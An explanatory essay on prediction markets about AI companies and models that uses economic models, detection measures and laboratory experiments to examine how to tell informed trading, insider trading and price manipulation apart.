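# Telling informed dissent from manipulation in prediction markets on AI developments

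## Prediction markets on AI and the traders who move them

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. The usual kind, an event contract, pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who buys one for 66 cents will either gain 34 cents or lose 66, so the bet is worth taking only if the event has about a two-in-three chance or better. People therefore read the price as a probability. Sports wagers make up much of the trading, but on the two largest exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, people also trade on what AI companies will announce, which model will lead a ranking, what an AI company will be worth and what governments will do about AI.

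The price of an AI contract sometimes jumps when no public news has appeared. The trader behind the move may have analysed public facts better than anyone else, or may work at the company concerned. The trader may also be trying to mislead people who read the price, be able to bring the event about, or simply be confident in a wrong idea. The reason for the move matters beyond the exchanges because the prices now circulate as forecasts. The Associated Press article *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026) reports that Polymarket has signed partnerships with news organisations including CNBC and CNN, and promotes its markets as a better guide to the future than polls or pundits.

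### How an event contract works

In August 2026 Polymarket opened a market on the initial public offering (IPO) of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The market consisted of eight linked event contracts, seven for ranges of value and one for the case in which no IPO took place by the end of 2027. In early November, about two weeks before the company listed, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed these figures:

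| Outcome | Displayed price | Cost of a Yes share | Cost of a No share | Volume to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.25 trillion | 1.5% | 2.4¢ | 99.4¢ | $12,323 |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 6.5% | 7.8¢ | 94.9¢ | $19,467 |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 65.5% | 68.3¢ | 37.3¢ | $67,976 |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 18% | 21¢ | 85¢ | $127,216 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 7% | 11.1¢ | 96.8¢ | $52,326 |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | under 1% | 0.6¢ | 99.7¢ | $17,232 |
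| $2.50 trillion or more | under 1% | 0.3¢ | 99.8¢ | $12,378 |
| No IPO by end of 2027 | 2% | 2.5¢ | 99.3¢ | $10,447 |

According to Polymarket's documentation, these prices come from an order book, the list of all open offers to buy and sell, rather than from Polymarket itself. The highest price anyone will pay is the bid, the lowest price anyone will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Yes and No shares are two sides of one bet. If one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the offers add up to 1 dollar, which the exchange converts into one Yes share and one No share.

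A No share on offer at 37.3 cents is therefore equivalent to a bid of 62.7 cents for Yes. The leading range had a bid of 62.7 cents and an ask of 68.3, and the displayed 65.5 percent was the midpoint between them. Nobody could trade at that midpoint immediately. A buyer of 100 Yes shares paid $68.30, and stood to gain $31.70 if Anthropic's value landed in the range and lose the $68.30 if it did not. Leaving fees aside, a trader who puts the true probability at q expects to make q minus 0.683 dollars on each Yes share, or 0.627 minus q on each No share. Anyone whose estimate fell between 62.7 and 68.3 percent had no profitable immediate trade. Traders can also sell before the contract settles, so a person can profit from a rise in price without being right about the event.

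The spread limits how much small disagreements can show up in a price. One Yes share in each of the eight outcomes cost $1.14 in total for a certain payout of $1, while the eight midpoints added up to about $1.01. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, a study of Polymarket's order book, argues more generally that as trading costs rise, prices reflect less of a weak informational signal.

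Depth is the number of shares on offer at each price. It determines price impact, which is how far a given amount of one-sided trading moves the price. Volume is a poor substitute for depth. The Anthropic market's $319,365 of volume had built up over eleven weeks and eight contracts, at a little over $4,000 a day. Suppose sellers of the leading range had offered 500 shares at 68.3 cents, 1,000 at 70 cents and 2,000 at 75 cents. A single order for 2,500 shares would have used up the two cheaper batches and half of the third, for $1,791.50. The lowest ask would then have been 75 cents, with the bid unchanged at 62.7 cents.

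When the spread is wider than 10 cents, Polymarket displays the price of the last trade instead of the midpoint. In the illustration, the displayed probability would therefore have risen from 65.5 to 75 percent after one person spent less than $1,800. The midpoint can also move without a trade. In the $2.00 to $2.25 trillion range, the bid was 3.2 cents and the ask was 11.1, and a new bid of 10 cents would have raised the displayed probability from about 7 to about 10.5 percent. A few orders may therefore determine the odds that a headline reports for an AI event.

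Resolution is the decision on whether the event happened, and it depends on the contract's exact wording. A related group of Polymarket contracts on Anthropic, whose rules ClearMarket reproduces, settles according to the company's market capitalisation at the closing price on its first trading day. Approved accounts propose the result through the UMA optimistic oracle, a blockchain system in which a proposed answer stands unless someone disputes it. Kalshi decides outcomes itself. Under a 2024 Kalshi rule filing, if missing data make the result impossible to determine, the exchange divides the payout between the two sides in the way it considers fair.

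Anthropic's first day of trading, 19 November 2026, showed how much a market's wording can matter. The shares sold at $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Those prices put the company at $2.01 trillion shortly before noon and roughly $1.75 trillion at the close, the boundary between two of Polymarket's ranges. The closing value was $1.749 trillion counting 18.0 billion shares and $1.759 trillion counting 18.1 billion. Duprey (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%* that the odds of a $1.5 trillion valuation dropped sharply that morning, and traced the drop to a detail of the share count. A reader who saw only the price might have suspected a leak or manipulation, but traders were arguing over how to calculate the valuation.

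### Polymarket and Kalshi

US regulators pushed Polymarket offshore in 2022, when it settled federal charges of running an unregistered derivatives market. It returned to the US at the end of 2025 by buying a licensed exchange, and now runs two businesses that it says it keeps separate. Polymarket US takes dollars, offers fewer contracts and is regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Polymarket International takes cryptocurrency and operates on a blockchain. Americans are legally barred from it, but the Associated Press notes that they have regularly found ways in. Todd Phillips, who studies prediction markets at the Roosevelt Institute, calls it the place "where anything goes". The Anthropic prices above come from the international exchange.

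Polymarket's trades settle on Polygon, a public blockchain, so anyone can see which account bought what, when and for how much. Each account is a wallet, and its owner may be unknown. Polymarket matches orders on its own systems and only completed trades reach the blockchain, so an order that someone posts to shift the midpoint and then withdraws does not appear there.

Kalshi, which dominates the US market, is regulated by the CFTC and, by contrast, must confirm the identity of everyone who trades. It says it collects each trader's full name, date of birth, phone number and address, and sometimes a government document, then checks traders against watchlists of politically exposed people and people under sanctions. The exchange therefore knows who is behind an order, but the public does not. The details it lists do not include an employer, and an engineer at an AI company would ordinarily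 pass the watchlist check, so Kalshi needs further evidence to connect a trader with a firm.

Kalshi prohibits wash trades, in which the same person is effectively both buyer and seller, and trades by people who have inside information or can influence the outcome, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. When it disciplines a user, it informs the CFTC. Roberts (2026) reports in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* that Polymarket published rules in March 2026 against trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips and betting by people who can influence the outcome. Roberts also argues that Polymarket's offshore exchange may be especially prone to insider trading, because its structure has left it outside US law.

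### What settles an AI contract, and who could know early

Who might know an answer in advance depends on what settles the contract. Contracts on company announcements and release dates settle on what the company does in public. On 19 October 2026, Kalshi traders put the chance that Anthropic would officially announce an IPO that year at 75 percent, the only one of 23 open contracts above even odds, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%* (2026). Executives, bankers, lawyers and accountants know of an IPO plan weeks ahead. For a model release, the people who know include engineers, marketing staff, outside testers, business partners and journalists who have agreed to hold a story. People who know the plan can still be wrong about the date, because launches slip.

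Rankings and benchmark scores are more open to outsiders. About halfway through October 2026, Polymarket's contract on the month's best AI model had Google at 70 percent, Anthropic at 23 and OpenAI below 1 (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*). Meta rose from about 1.5 to 3.5 percent after it launched new models, an ordinary response to public news. A Kalshi market settles on which company leads the coding table of LiveBench, a public benchmark whose questions change periodically so that models cannot memorise the answers. Settlement uses the table as it stands at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026, and later revisions do not count. If a company that Kalshi has not listed comes first, all nine existing contracts pay nothing.

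Traders and experts also clearly disagreed about that contract, with no sign of manipulation. In late August traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5 led the table with 85.99 points. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median chance of 35 percent and OpenAI 36.7 percent, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Most of the panel thought OpenAI might still release a specialised coding model before the deadline. A trader who agreed with the panel could have bought No on Anthropic for a little over 40 cents, with an expected value of about 65 cents. That would be informed dissent, a trade against the current price by someone with good reason to think it wrong, whether or not the panel turns out to be correct. The people with a real information advantage are those at the labs who have seen an unreleased model's scores, and whoever runs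 the benchmark.

Corporate events such as a chief executive's departure depend on a few people in a boardroom. On 9 November 2026, traders thought Jensen Huang would likely stay on as head of the chipmaker Nvidia after a personal scandal (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now*). He resigned on 12 November. On 14 November, Polymarket's *Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?* showed a 5.8 percent chance of a return by the end of the month, 10.8 percent by the end of the year and 31 percent by the end of 2027. The odds were still 11 percent on the night of Sunday 22 November, hours before Huang got the job back. More than $11 million had changed hands across three related contracts on the two exchanges (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11% on Sunday*). Directors, their lawyers and a few executives would have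 known before the announcement. Insiders have less certainty about the outcome of a valuation contract. The bankers on Anthropic's IPO knew the offer price and the share count early, but nobody could know where the shares would close.

In markets on laws and government decisions, the people with inside information may also include officials, legislative staff, lobbyists and the companies under review. In October 2026 Kalshi looked into a handful of small long-shot bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). Traders could make the same kind of bet on AI policy, and a government decision can also affect other contracts. Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, three days after its announcement, because of US export controls, and returned on 1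 July. An official who knew about the controls beforehand would also have had valuable information about the benchmark contracts.

### Who might be behind a sharp move

The single buyer who lifts the price from 65.5 to 75 percent in the illustration above could be an outside analyst who has read Anthropic's filing more carefully than others and counted the shares correctly. Analysts want profit and can earn it only by being right more often than the price implies, so over time their trades make prices more accurate.

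An insider has the same financial motive as an informed dissenter and usually the same effect on the market. The difference is that the insider trades on material facts that are not public and that they obtained through a position of trust. Prosecutors and journalists have looked closely at such cases, including ones involving OpenAI and Google. Insiders can still be wrong. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Pro ran late because it had trouble meeting internal performance targets, and an employee who had bet on the original schedule would have traded on inside information and lost.

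A price manipulator buys to influence people who read the price. They may want to make a company look like the front-runner before a share sale, or to discourage a rival's backers, and any profit comes from outside the contract. Their trades push the price away from what they believe, and so usually away from the truth. In the illustration, someone who thought the chance was 65.5 percent would have paid $1,791.50 for shares they valued at about $1,637.50, an expected loss of $154. That is a small expense for a ten-point jump, provided nobody sells into it.

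Outcome manipulation means interfering with the event or the source that settles the contract. In the LiveBench market, someone could tamper with the table, or a lab employee who holds a position could arrange for a model to appear just before the deadline. The price may then predict the contract's outcome accurately but be a worse guide to which company makes the best coding model.

Overconfident bettors sincerely believe what their trades imply but are wrong more often than they think. If one of them places a large bet in a thin market, the price chart can look the same as it would after a leak, at least until others trade against the move. Economists call people whose trades carry no information about the outcome noise traders, and this includes overconfident bettors with no real insight.

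Hedgers may knowingly accept an unfavourable price. An investor who bought into Anthropic in its May 2026 private funding round, at a valuation of $965 billion, might fear a poor debut. Yes shares in the range under $1.25 trillion cost 2.4 cents each. The investor might buy many of them while believing the true chance to be 1 percent, as a homeowner buys fire insurance. This pushes the price slightly too high, though the investor doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

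Accuracy and legality are therefore separate questions. An insider usually moves the price towards the truth and a price manipulator moves it away, yet both may be breaking the law. In the Nvidia contracts, an honest mistake is enough to explain why traders misjudged Huang's resignation on 9 November. The 11 percent price shortly before his return was not clearly a mistake, since events with an 11 percent chance happen about one time in nine. But the analytics firm Bubblemaps flagged 16 newly funded Polymarket accounts that had bet on the return and made about $350,000. The Defiant's *Bubblemaps Flags Bets Ahead of Huang's Nvidia Return* (2026) found public records that confirm individual bets but do not establish that the bettors had inside information.

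The sixteen new accounts and the small bets on the press secretary are reasons to investigate. But when many people place cheap bets on many names, someone will pick the right one by chance. An analyst who has worked out the answer and a director who has voted on it would buy the same shares at the same price, so investigators may not be able to tell from the trades alone which of them is buying.

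## What models of trading say a price move reveals

An order to buy an event contract shows that someone wanted it at that price, but not why. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s from the position of the market maker, a trader who keeps offers to buy and sell open at the same time and tries to earn the spread between them. Some of the people who take those offers know more than the market maker, who has to set prices without knowing which ones they are. Most of this work concerns company shares, but the arithmetic is simpler for an event contract.

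### How a purchase changes the price

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) describes a market in which anonymous traders arrive one at a time, and each buys one unit, sells one unit or leaves. Some know something about the asset's value, and the rest trade for unrelated reasons. Competition keeps the market maker's expected profit on every trade at zero, so the ask must equal the asset's expected value given that the next trader buys, and the bid must equal its expected value given that the next trader sells.

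In a simple example, traders are betting on whether an AI company will release a model by the end of the month, and public evidence puts the chance at 30 percent. Twenty percent of the traders know the answer, and they buy if the release is coming and sell if it is not. The other 80 percent buy or sell at random with equal probability. If the release is coming, the next trader buys with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If it is not, only the random traders buy, so the probability is 0.4. A purchase is therefore 1.5 times as likely when the release is coming as when it is not.

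By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds rise by the same factor of 1.5. A 30 percent chance means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.429. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.643, a probability of 39.1 percent, so the market maker asks 39.1 cents. The same steps for a sale give a bid of 22.2 cents. The market maker breaks even at this ask. Out of every 100 arrivals, about 6 are informed buyers, on whom the market maker loses 60.9 cents each, and 40 are random buyers, on whom it gains 9.1 cents each on average. The loss and the gain are both $3.65.

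If a is the informed share of traders, then after B purchases and S sales

odds after trading = odds before trading × ((1 + a) / (1 − a))^(B − S)

The price depends only on the excess of purchases over sales. Five purchases in a row lift it from 30 to about 76 percent, as do fifteen purchases mixed with ten sales.

The formula gives the same price whoever the buyers are, so one person who knew nothing about the release could push the price to 76 percent by making all five purchases. At 100 shares per purchase, that person would pay about $292 for 500 shares with an expected value of $150, and so lose about $142 on average. The formula also gives the same price whether buyers are acting on a leak or on good research. Glosten and Milgrom call their informed traders insiders, but add that they may simply be skilled at processing public information.

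The informed share also determines how quickly the price approaches the true value. Glosten and Milgrom show that doubling a small informed share roughly doubles the spread and cuts the number of trades needed to a quarter. If a release is going to happen, its price takes about 47 trades on average to rise from 30 to 95 percent when 20 percent of traders are informed, and about 189 when 10 percent are. Too many informed traders can close the market by making the spread so wide that nobody else will trade. In one of their examples, where ordinary customers are sensitive to price, a market maker facing 30 percent insiders cannot break even at any ask.

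### What changes when traders expect manipulation

Suppose 10 percent of traders are manipulators who always buy, and everyone knows it. The informed share stays at 20 percent and the random traders fall to 70 percent. The next trader buys with probability 0.65 if the release is coming and 0.45 if it is not, so each purchase multiplies the odds by 1.44 instead of 1.5. The table below compares this case with the original and with one in which there is a 10 percent chance that a single manipulator is making every trade.

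| Purchases in a row | No manipulators | 10% of traders are manipulators | 10% chance that one manipulator makes every trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 39.1% | 38.2% | 37.4% |
| 2 | 49.1% | 47.2% | 42.7% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 56.4% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 65.1% | 43.0% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 72.9% | 40.0% |

When manipulators arrive at random among the other traders, market makers who expect them lower the price after five purchases by less than four points. This adjustment still removes the bias on average. A sale takes the price down to 21.4 percent instead of 22.2, because manipulators never sell. Purchases make up 51 percent of trades and sales 49 percent, and the price after the next trade averages exactly 30 percent. If market makers ignored the manipulators, prices would average 30.8 percent after one trade and 31.6 percent after two.

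The discount applies to every buyer, so five outsiders with good evidence that the release is coming would also move the price only to 73 percent. Informed dissenters therefore pay slightly less, but others are a little less likely to notice their dissent.

The last column of the table differs because the trades are no longer independent. The price peaks at 44.5 percent after three purchases and then falls as the buying continues. An unbroken run of purchases is unusual in an ordinary market, so after five the probability that one manipulator is behind them has risen from 10 to 78 percent.

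But an insider could make all five purchases too. If there is also a 10 percent chance that one trader who knows the answer is making every trade, the price after five purchases is 51 percent. The same five purchases can justify a price of 40, 51, 73 or 76 percent, depending on how common manipulators and insiders were beforehand, which the trades themselves do not show. Glosten and Milgrom allow informed orders to arrive in bunches, but they assume the market maker knows how likely this is. There is hardly any history from which to estimate that likelihood for one AI company's release date. Mainly for this reason, order flow, meaning purchases minus sales over a period, cannot identify a motive by itself.

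### How an insider hides

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, each trade is for a single unit. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) lets an insider choose how much to trade. The insider knows the asset's value, v, while the market makers know only that it has an average of p₀ and a standard deviation of S. Noise traders buy or sell a random net quantity u, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The insider submits an order x without seeing u. Market makers see only the total, x + u, and set the price equal to the value they expect given that total.

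Suppose the price rises by an amount λ for each share of net buying. The insider's expected profit is then (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is largest when x = (v − p₀) / 2λ. Market makers who understand this strategy work out how much of the order flow is likely to come from the insider, and the two sides' choices are consistent only if

x = (σ / S)(v − p₀)

p = p₀ + λ(x + u), with λ = S / 2σ

Price impact, λ, is high when insiders may know a lot and low when there is plenty of noise trading. Kyle proved that his one-period model has only one equilibrium with linear rules, and *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (2026) rules out nonlinear ones. This matters to researchers who estimate λ from market data, because the model then gives it only one value.

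Suppose a contract trades at 30 cents, private information typically shifts its fair value by 10 cents, and noise traders' net orders are typically around 1,000 shares. Each 1,000 shares of net buying then moves the price by 5 cents. An insider who knows the fair value is 50 cents buys 2,000 shares, pays 40 cents a share on average and expects to make $200. Buying 1,000 or 3,000 shares would make only $150 on average. The insider moves the price only halfway to the fair value because buying more would raise the price of every share in the order.

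Noise trades hide the insider's buying. With no noise traders, any net buying would reveal the insider, and the price would jump to 50 cents. If noise trading doubled, the insider would buy 4,000 shares, the price would still average 40 cents and the expected profit would double to $400. Kyle also modeled trading over many rounds. The insider then buys gradually, and as the rounds become more frequent, the price comes to reflect all of the private information by the end. At any moment the insider's trading is small compared with the noise, but it keeps pushing the price in the same direction while noise trades cancel out.

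An uninformed manipulator who bought the same 2,000 shares would also move the price to 40 cents, and would expect to lose $200 because the shares are worth 30 cents each. Market makers cannot distinguish the manipulator from the insider. The manipulator's expected loss grows with the square of the price move, so a 20-cent move would cost $800. With half as much noise trading, the same move would cost $400, because each share bought would move the price twice as far. A thin AI contract in which traders fear insiders is therefore cheap to manipulate.

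Several of Kyle's assumptions fit such a contract badly. Kyle assumes that an asset's value follows a bell curve, while an event contract ends at 0 or 1 dollar, but *Insider Trading in Continuous Time* (Back, 1992) solves the continuous version of the model for general distributions of value. A bigger problem is that Kyle's market makers are indifferent to risk and will take any quantity. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) points out that in event markets the risk of holding a position is concentrated near resolution, and market makers cannot offset it by trading an underlying asset. A market maker who has sold 10,000 Yes shares at 70 cents loses $3,000 if the event happens, and so may raise the price sharply after a large purchase just to avoid selling more.

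Kyle's model also assumes a single insider who is certain of the outcome. At an AI lab, dozens of people may know a launch date, each has a reason to trade before the others do, and the date may slip. The model assumes, too, that market makers cannot see who placed which orders. Polymarket makes each wallet's trades public, so an insider is easier to spot unless they split their purchases among several wallets.

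### A manipulator as a source of noise

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to a Kyle-style market, a trader who wants to profit but also wants the price to be close to some target. If the other traders are uncertain about the target, its average value has no effect on prices, and greater uncertainty can make prices more accurate on average.

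Suppose market makers for the contract at 30 cents expect a manipulator to buy 2,000 shares, give or take about 1,000. They subtract 2,000 from the order flow before setting the price. If the manipulator buys exactly 2,000, the price does not move. If the manipulator buys 3,000, the price rises by about 3.5 cents, as it would after any other surprise of 1,000 shares. If the manipulator buys nothing, the price falls by about 7 cents. A manipulator with a well-known bias may therefore have to keep buying just to keep the price from falling.

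The part of the manipulator's trading that market makers cannot predict behaves like noise trading. It raises the standard deviation of total noise from 1,000 shares to about 1,400. In Kyle's model, extra noise alone leaves price accuracy unchanged, because the insider trades more and the price still reflects half of what the insider knows. The gain in accuracy has to come from people who would not otherwise have been informed. The expected profit from knowing the fair value is half of σ times S, which is $50 without the manipulator and about $71 with one. Research that costs $60 would therefore lose money without the manipulator and make money with one.

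Hanson's *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, restates the argument. A single purchase by a manipulator can raise the price, because other traders think the buyer may know something. Averaged over all the trades a manipulator might make, though, the possibility of manipulation attracts better-informed traders, who expect to win money from the manipulators. In the comments, a reader asked how the market distinguishes a trader who knows something from one who only wants others to think so. The reply was "Ex post, it doesn't; ex ante, it does." On that view, the price correctly reflects the mixture of insiders and manipulators on average, but it doesn't show which kind of trader is behind a given move. The average is useful for designing a market, but someone trying to explain one jump in one AI contract still has to work out whether the trader knew something.

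### When the correction fails

The result rests on strong assumptions. Hanson and Oprea list several in a passage from the paper that a commenter quoted on Overcoming Bias: traders are risk-neutral, trading is free, budgets are unlimited, and everyone knows how strongly the single manipulator wants to move the price. They accept that readers may question how relevant such models are. Three departures from these assumptions matter most for AI contracts.

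Manipulation can make a price less accurate when the manipulator has few informed rivals. Research can improve an outsider's forecast of a benchmark ranking, but it cannot reveal how a board voted yesterday. If the only people who know are employees who obey the rules against trading, the chance to profit from noise trades will not draw them in, and the manipulated price stays wrong. Kyle notes that noise trades make the price wander and the insider's trading brings it back towards the true value. Uninformed traders may add to the error. In *Chasing Noise* (Mendel and Shleifer, 2010), rational traders without information sometimes mistake noise for information and trade in the same direction. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), modelling share trading, reach a conclusion that conflicts with Hanson and Oprea's. They find that when more people seek information, competition to buy increases, which makes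 it easier for a manipulator to sell at a high price. The number of people watching a contract is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists manipulation. It matters more whether they can learn the answer from a source other than the price.

Capital also limits how well traders correct distorted prices. If a push raises a contract from a fair 30 cents to 33, a No share costs 67 cents and is worth 70, an expected gain of 4.5 percent. On a contract that settles in 14 months, that is less than 4 percent a year, and the buyer has a three-in-ten chance of losing everything. Small distortions in long-dated contracts may therefore last, because correcting them hardly pays. Correcting large ones offers a better return but requires more money, and *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found in laboratory experiments that well-funded manipulators can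 destroy the information in prices.

A manipulator who wants a headline needs the price to hold only until a journalist copies it. Very short contracts also leave other traders little time to respond. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise over five minutes, where a holder could win by trading Bitcoin itself just before the close. Net orders on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50 percent in the last ten seconds, compared with about 7 percent for the fifteen-minute version. These traders were manipulating the outcome instead of the odds, but the paper's model contains the same discounting as Hanson and Oprea's. The more likely market makers think it is that a late purchase is manipulation, the less it moves the price, so the manipulator does best by entering only some of the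 time.

### The probability of informed trading

Researchers have tried to measure how much of a market's trading comes from informed traders. The best-known measure, the probability of informed trading or PIN, comes from Easley, Kiefer and colleagues (1996). On any day there is a probability α that some traders have private news. If they do, informed orders arrive at an average rate of μ a day, all purchases if the news is good and all sales if it is bad. Uninformed purchases and uninformed sales each arrive at a rate of ε whether or not there is news. The informed share of all orders is then

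PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

Researchers can't observe α, μ or ε directly, so they count the purchases and sales on each of many days and choose the values that make those counts most likely. Suppose a contract has 40 purchases and 40 sales on a typical quiet day, but 40 percent of days have about 50 extra orders on one side. Then α is 0.4, μ is 50, ε is 40 and PIN is 20 percent. Easley and colleagues' main empirical finding was that PIN is lower for heavily traded shares.

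The method treats one-sided trading as a sign of information, so a manipulator can raise the estimate. In the example, 24 of 60 days would have private news. If a manipulator placed 50 extra purchases on each of six quiet days, those days would look exactly like days of good news. The estimate of α would rise to 0.5 and PIN to about 24 percent, even though nobody had learned anything new. An overconfident bettor who placed the same orders would have the same effect.

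PIN also needs many comparable days, while an AI contract may be open for only a few weeks and have one piece of private news. It counts orders regardless of size, so a trader can change it by splitting one order into fifty. Other methods share PIN's main weakness. Back, Crotty and Li (2014) fitted a Kyle-type model to intraday trading to divide share returns into a part due to public information and a part that order flow conveys. A manipulator's push is also order flow, so it would count as private information. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) infers the mix of hidden trader types from prices and volume, without using individual orders. Scores that researchers have built for Polymarket add the history of each wallet.

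### What can separate the motives

An insider and a manipulator may buy the same shares at the same price. The insider wants to hold as many shares as possible as cheaply as possible, while the manipulator wants the price to be high and would rather not hold the shares. They should therefore behave differently before and after the price jumps, and in other markets.

If the buyer knew something, the price should on average hold after the buying stops, until the news confirms it. If the buyer knew nothing, informed traders should sell and push it back down. In the Bitcoin contracts, Dai and colleagues found that the late movement in Bitcoin's price reversed within ten seconds, by about a quarter when the bet was close to even and by a tenth otherwise. In the model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), later trades also undo part of a manipulator's push, more slowly as the price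 approaches its old level. The price should return faster and more fully when there are many traders and they rely less on the price to form their own beliefs.

A reversal is evidence that the move contained little information, but it is as consistent with an honest mistake as with manipulation. Small reversals show even less, because they can come from the gap between the bid and the ask. In the Anthropic valuation market, with a bid of 62.7 cents and an ask of 68.3, a purchase followed by a sale would have lowered the last traded price by 5.6 cents without anyone changing their mind. If no other trader knows the answer, a manipulated price may stay high until the market resolves. A jump that lasts is much better evidence of information in a busy market than in a thin one.

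An insider pays less than a contract is worth and so profits over many trades, whereas a manipulator may accept losses on the contract to profit elsewhere. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (Ledgerwood and Carpenter, 2021) treats uneconomic trading, meaning trades that make no sense on their own, as a trigger that moves a price to benefit a larger position tied to it. For an AI contract, that position might be shares in the company. A high price alone is not a sign of uneconomic trading, because someone who knows that an event will happen gains by paying 95 cents for a contract that pays $1. A stronger sign is a buyer who takes every offer within a few seconds with no need to hurry, or who buys again each time the price slips back.

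The outcome of one contract is weak evidence of whether a trader was informed or manipulating the price. If an event's true chance is 30 percent, a manipulator who bets on it will win three times in ten and look like an insider. Losses are ambiguous too, because hedgers expect to lose and insiders may too, for a time. *Informed Manipulation* shows that insiders may have an incentive to trade in the wrong direction and take short-term losses, which misleads the market and gives them a better price later. Vives (2009) reviews similar models in *Information and Learning in Markets*. A long record of losses by the same account, together with a position elsewhere that gains from the price, would be much harder to explain innocently than a single bad trade.

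In Kyle's model, an insider trades gradually and benefits from noise trading, so busy hours suit an insider. In Back's version of the model, the insider never places a single large block. A manipulator can move the price further with the same money when few others are trading. Of the Bitcoin cycles that Dai and colleagues classified as manipulated, 44 percent fell on weekends, against 27 percent of normal cycles. A manipulator may also buy just before a press deadline or a funding announcement, when more people will see the price.

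Some informed traders have good reason to hurry, such as an employee who learns on Sunday that a launch is on Monday, or one who thinks colleagues are also trading. Easley and O'Hara (1987), in *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets*, find that informed traders prefer larger trades at any given price, which is why market makers treat large orders with suspicion. Splitting an order among many wallets is also an ambiguous sign, because insiders do it to stay hidden and manipulators can do it to make one person's buying look like the opinion of many. In the earlier example, five purchases moved the price to 76 percent when they appeared independent, but only to 40 percent when traders suspected a single manipulator.

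**Related contracts.** Information about one event usually bears on others. Someone who knows that a model will launch on Thursday can buy the release contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, or the contract on which company will lead a ranking at the end of the month, and should prefer whichever is most underpriced given what they know. A manipulator only needs to move the price that people quote. If a release contract jumps by 20 points and the ranking contract that depends on the same model doesn't move, the jump is less likely to reflect real news. This test works best when the contracts are liquid enough that real news would move them, and a manipulator with enough money can defeat it by moving them all.

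Some contracts are linked exactly. In the Anthropic valuation market, exactly one of the eight Yes shares would pay out, and the eight bids added up to 87.8 cents in early November. If a manipulator had raised the bid for the leading range from 62.7 cents to 80 and the other bids had not changed, the total would have been about $1.05. Anyone could have sold one Yes share in every range for that total and owed only $1 at resolution, making about 5 cents before fees without an opinion on Anthropic's value. A buyer with real information about the leading range gives other traders a reason to lower their bids on the remaining ranges, but a manipulator whom nobody believes has to keep buying from everyone who sells the full set.

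## Experiments that planted manipulators in markets

When a real trader pushes a price, nobody can observe what the price would otherwise have been, and the trader seldom admits why they did it. Experimenters avoid both problems by planting the manipulator themselves. Some have paid volunteers to distort small laboratory markets, and others have placed random bets in real markets and tracked the price afterwards. The results range from no effect to a complete loss of the information in the price, and much of that variation comes from differences in experimental design.

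### Paid manipulators in the laboratory

In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an experiment with an asset that would pay one of three amounts. They told half the traders one amount it would not pay and told the rest the other, so no trader knew the payout but the group had enough information to work it out. In some markets they also gave certain traders a bonus tied to the median price, which gave those traders a reason to push it up. According to Deck and colleagues, the manipulation failed because the other traders knew the direction of the bias and allowed for it. This agrees with Hanson and Oprea's later theory, in which an expected push does not affect the price.

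*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) added observers who watched the market without trading and had to guess the asset's value. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader saw a private signal that was right two times in three. Manipulators received a target value unrelated to the true one, and a bonus that grew with the share of observers who guessed the target. They tried to move the price, but this did not make the observers' guesses less accurate.

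Deck and colleagues used the same kind of signal but gave the manipulator far more money and no penalty for trading losses. Eight traders bought and sold a contract worth 0 or 100 in 20 three-minute rounds. Each signal doubles or halves the odds, so five signals for 100 and three for 0 give odds of 4 to 1 and justify a price of 80. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes, which showed how confident they were. A manipulator joined in 16 of the 20 rounds. The manipulator knew the true outcome, held a third of all the money in the market and earned money only from the forecasters' mistakes, receiving $6.25 a round if they split their budgets evenly and $12.50 if they put everything on the wrong outcome. The others knew a manipulator might be present, but not in which rounds.

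In the session without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the price that the signals justified was 0.69. It was 0.59 in a session where the ordinary traders had more cash, and 0.02 in the session with manipulators. The ten forecasters in that session who had no earlier experience did worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.51 between their bets and the truth.

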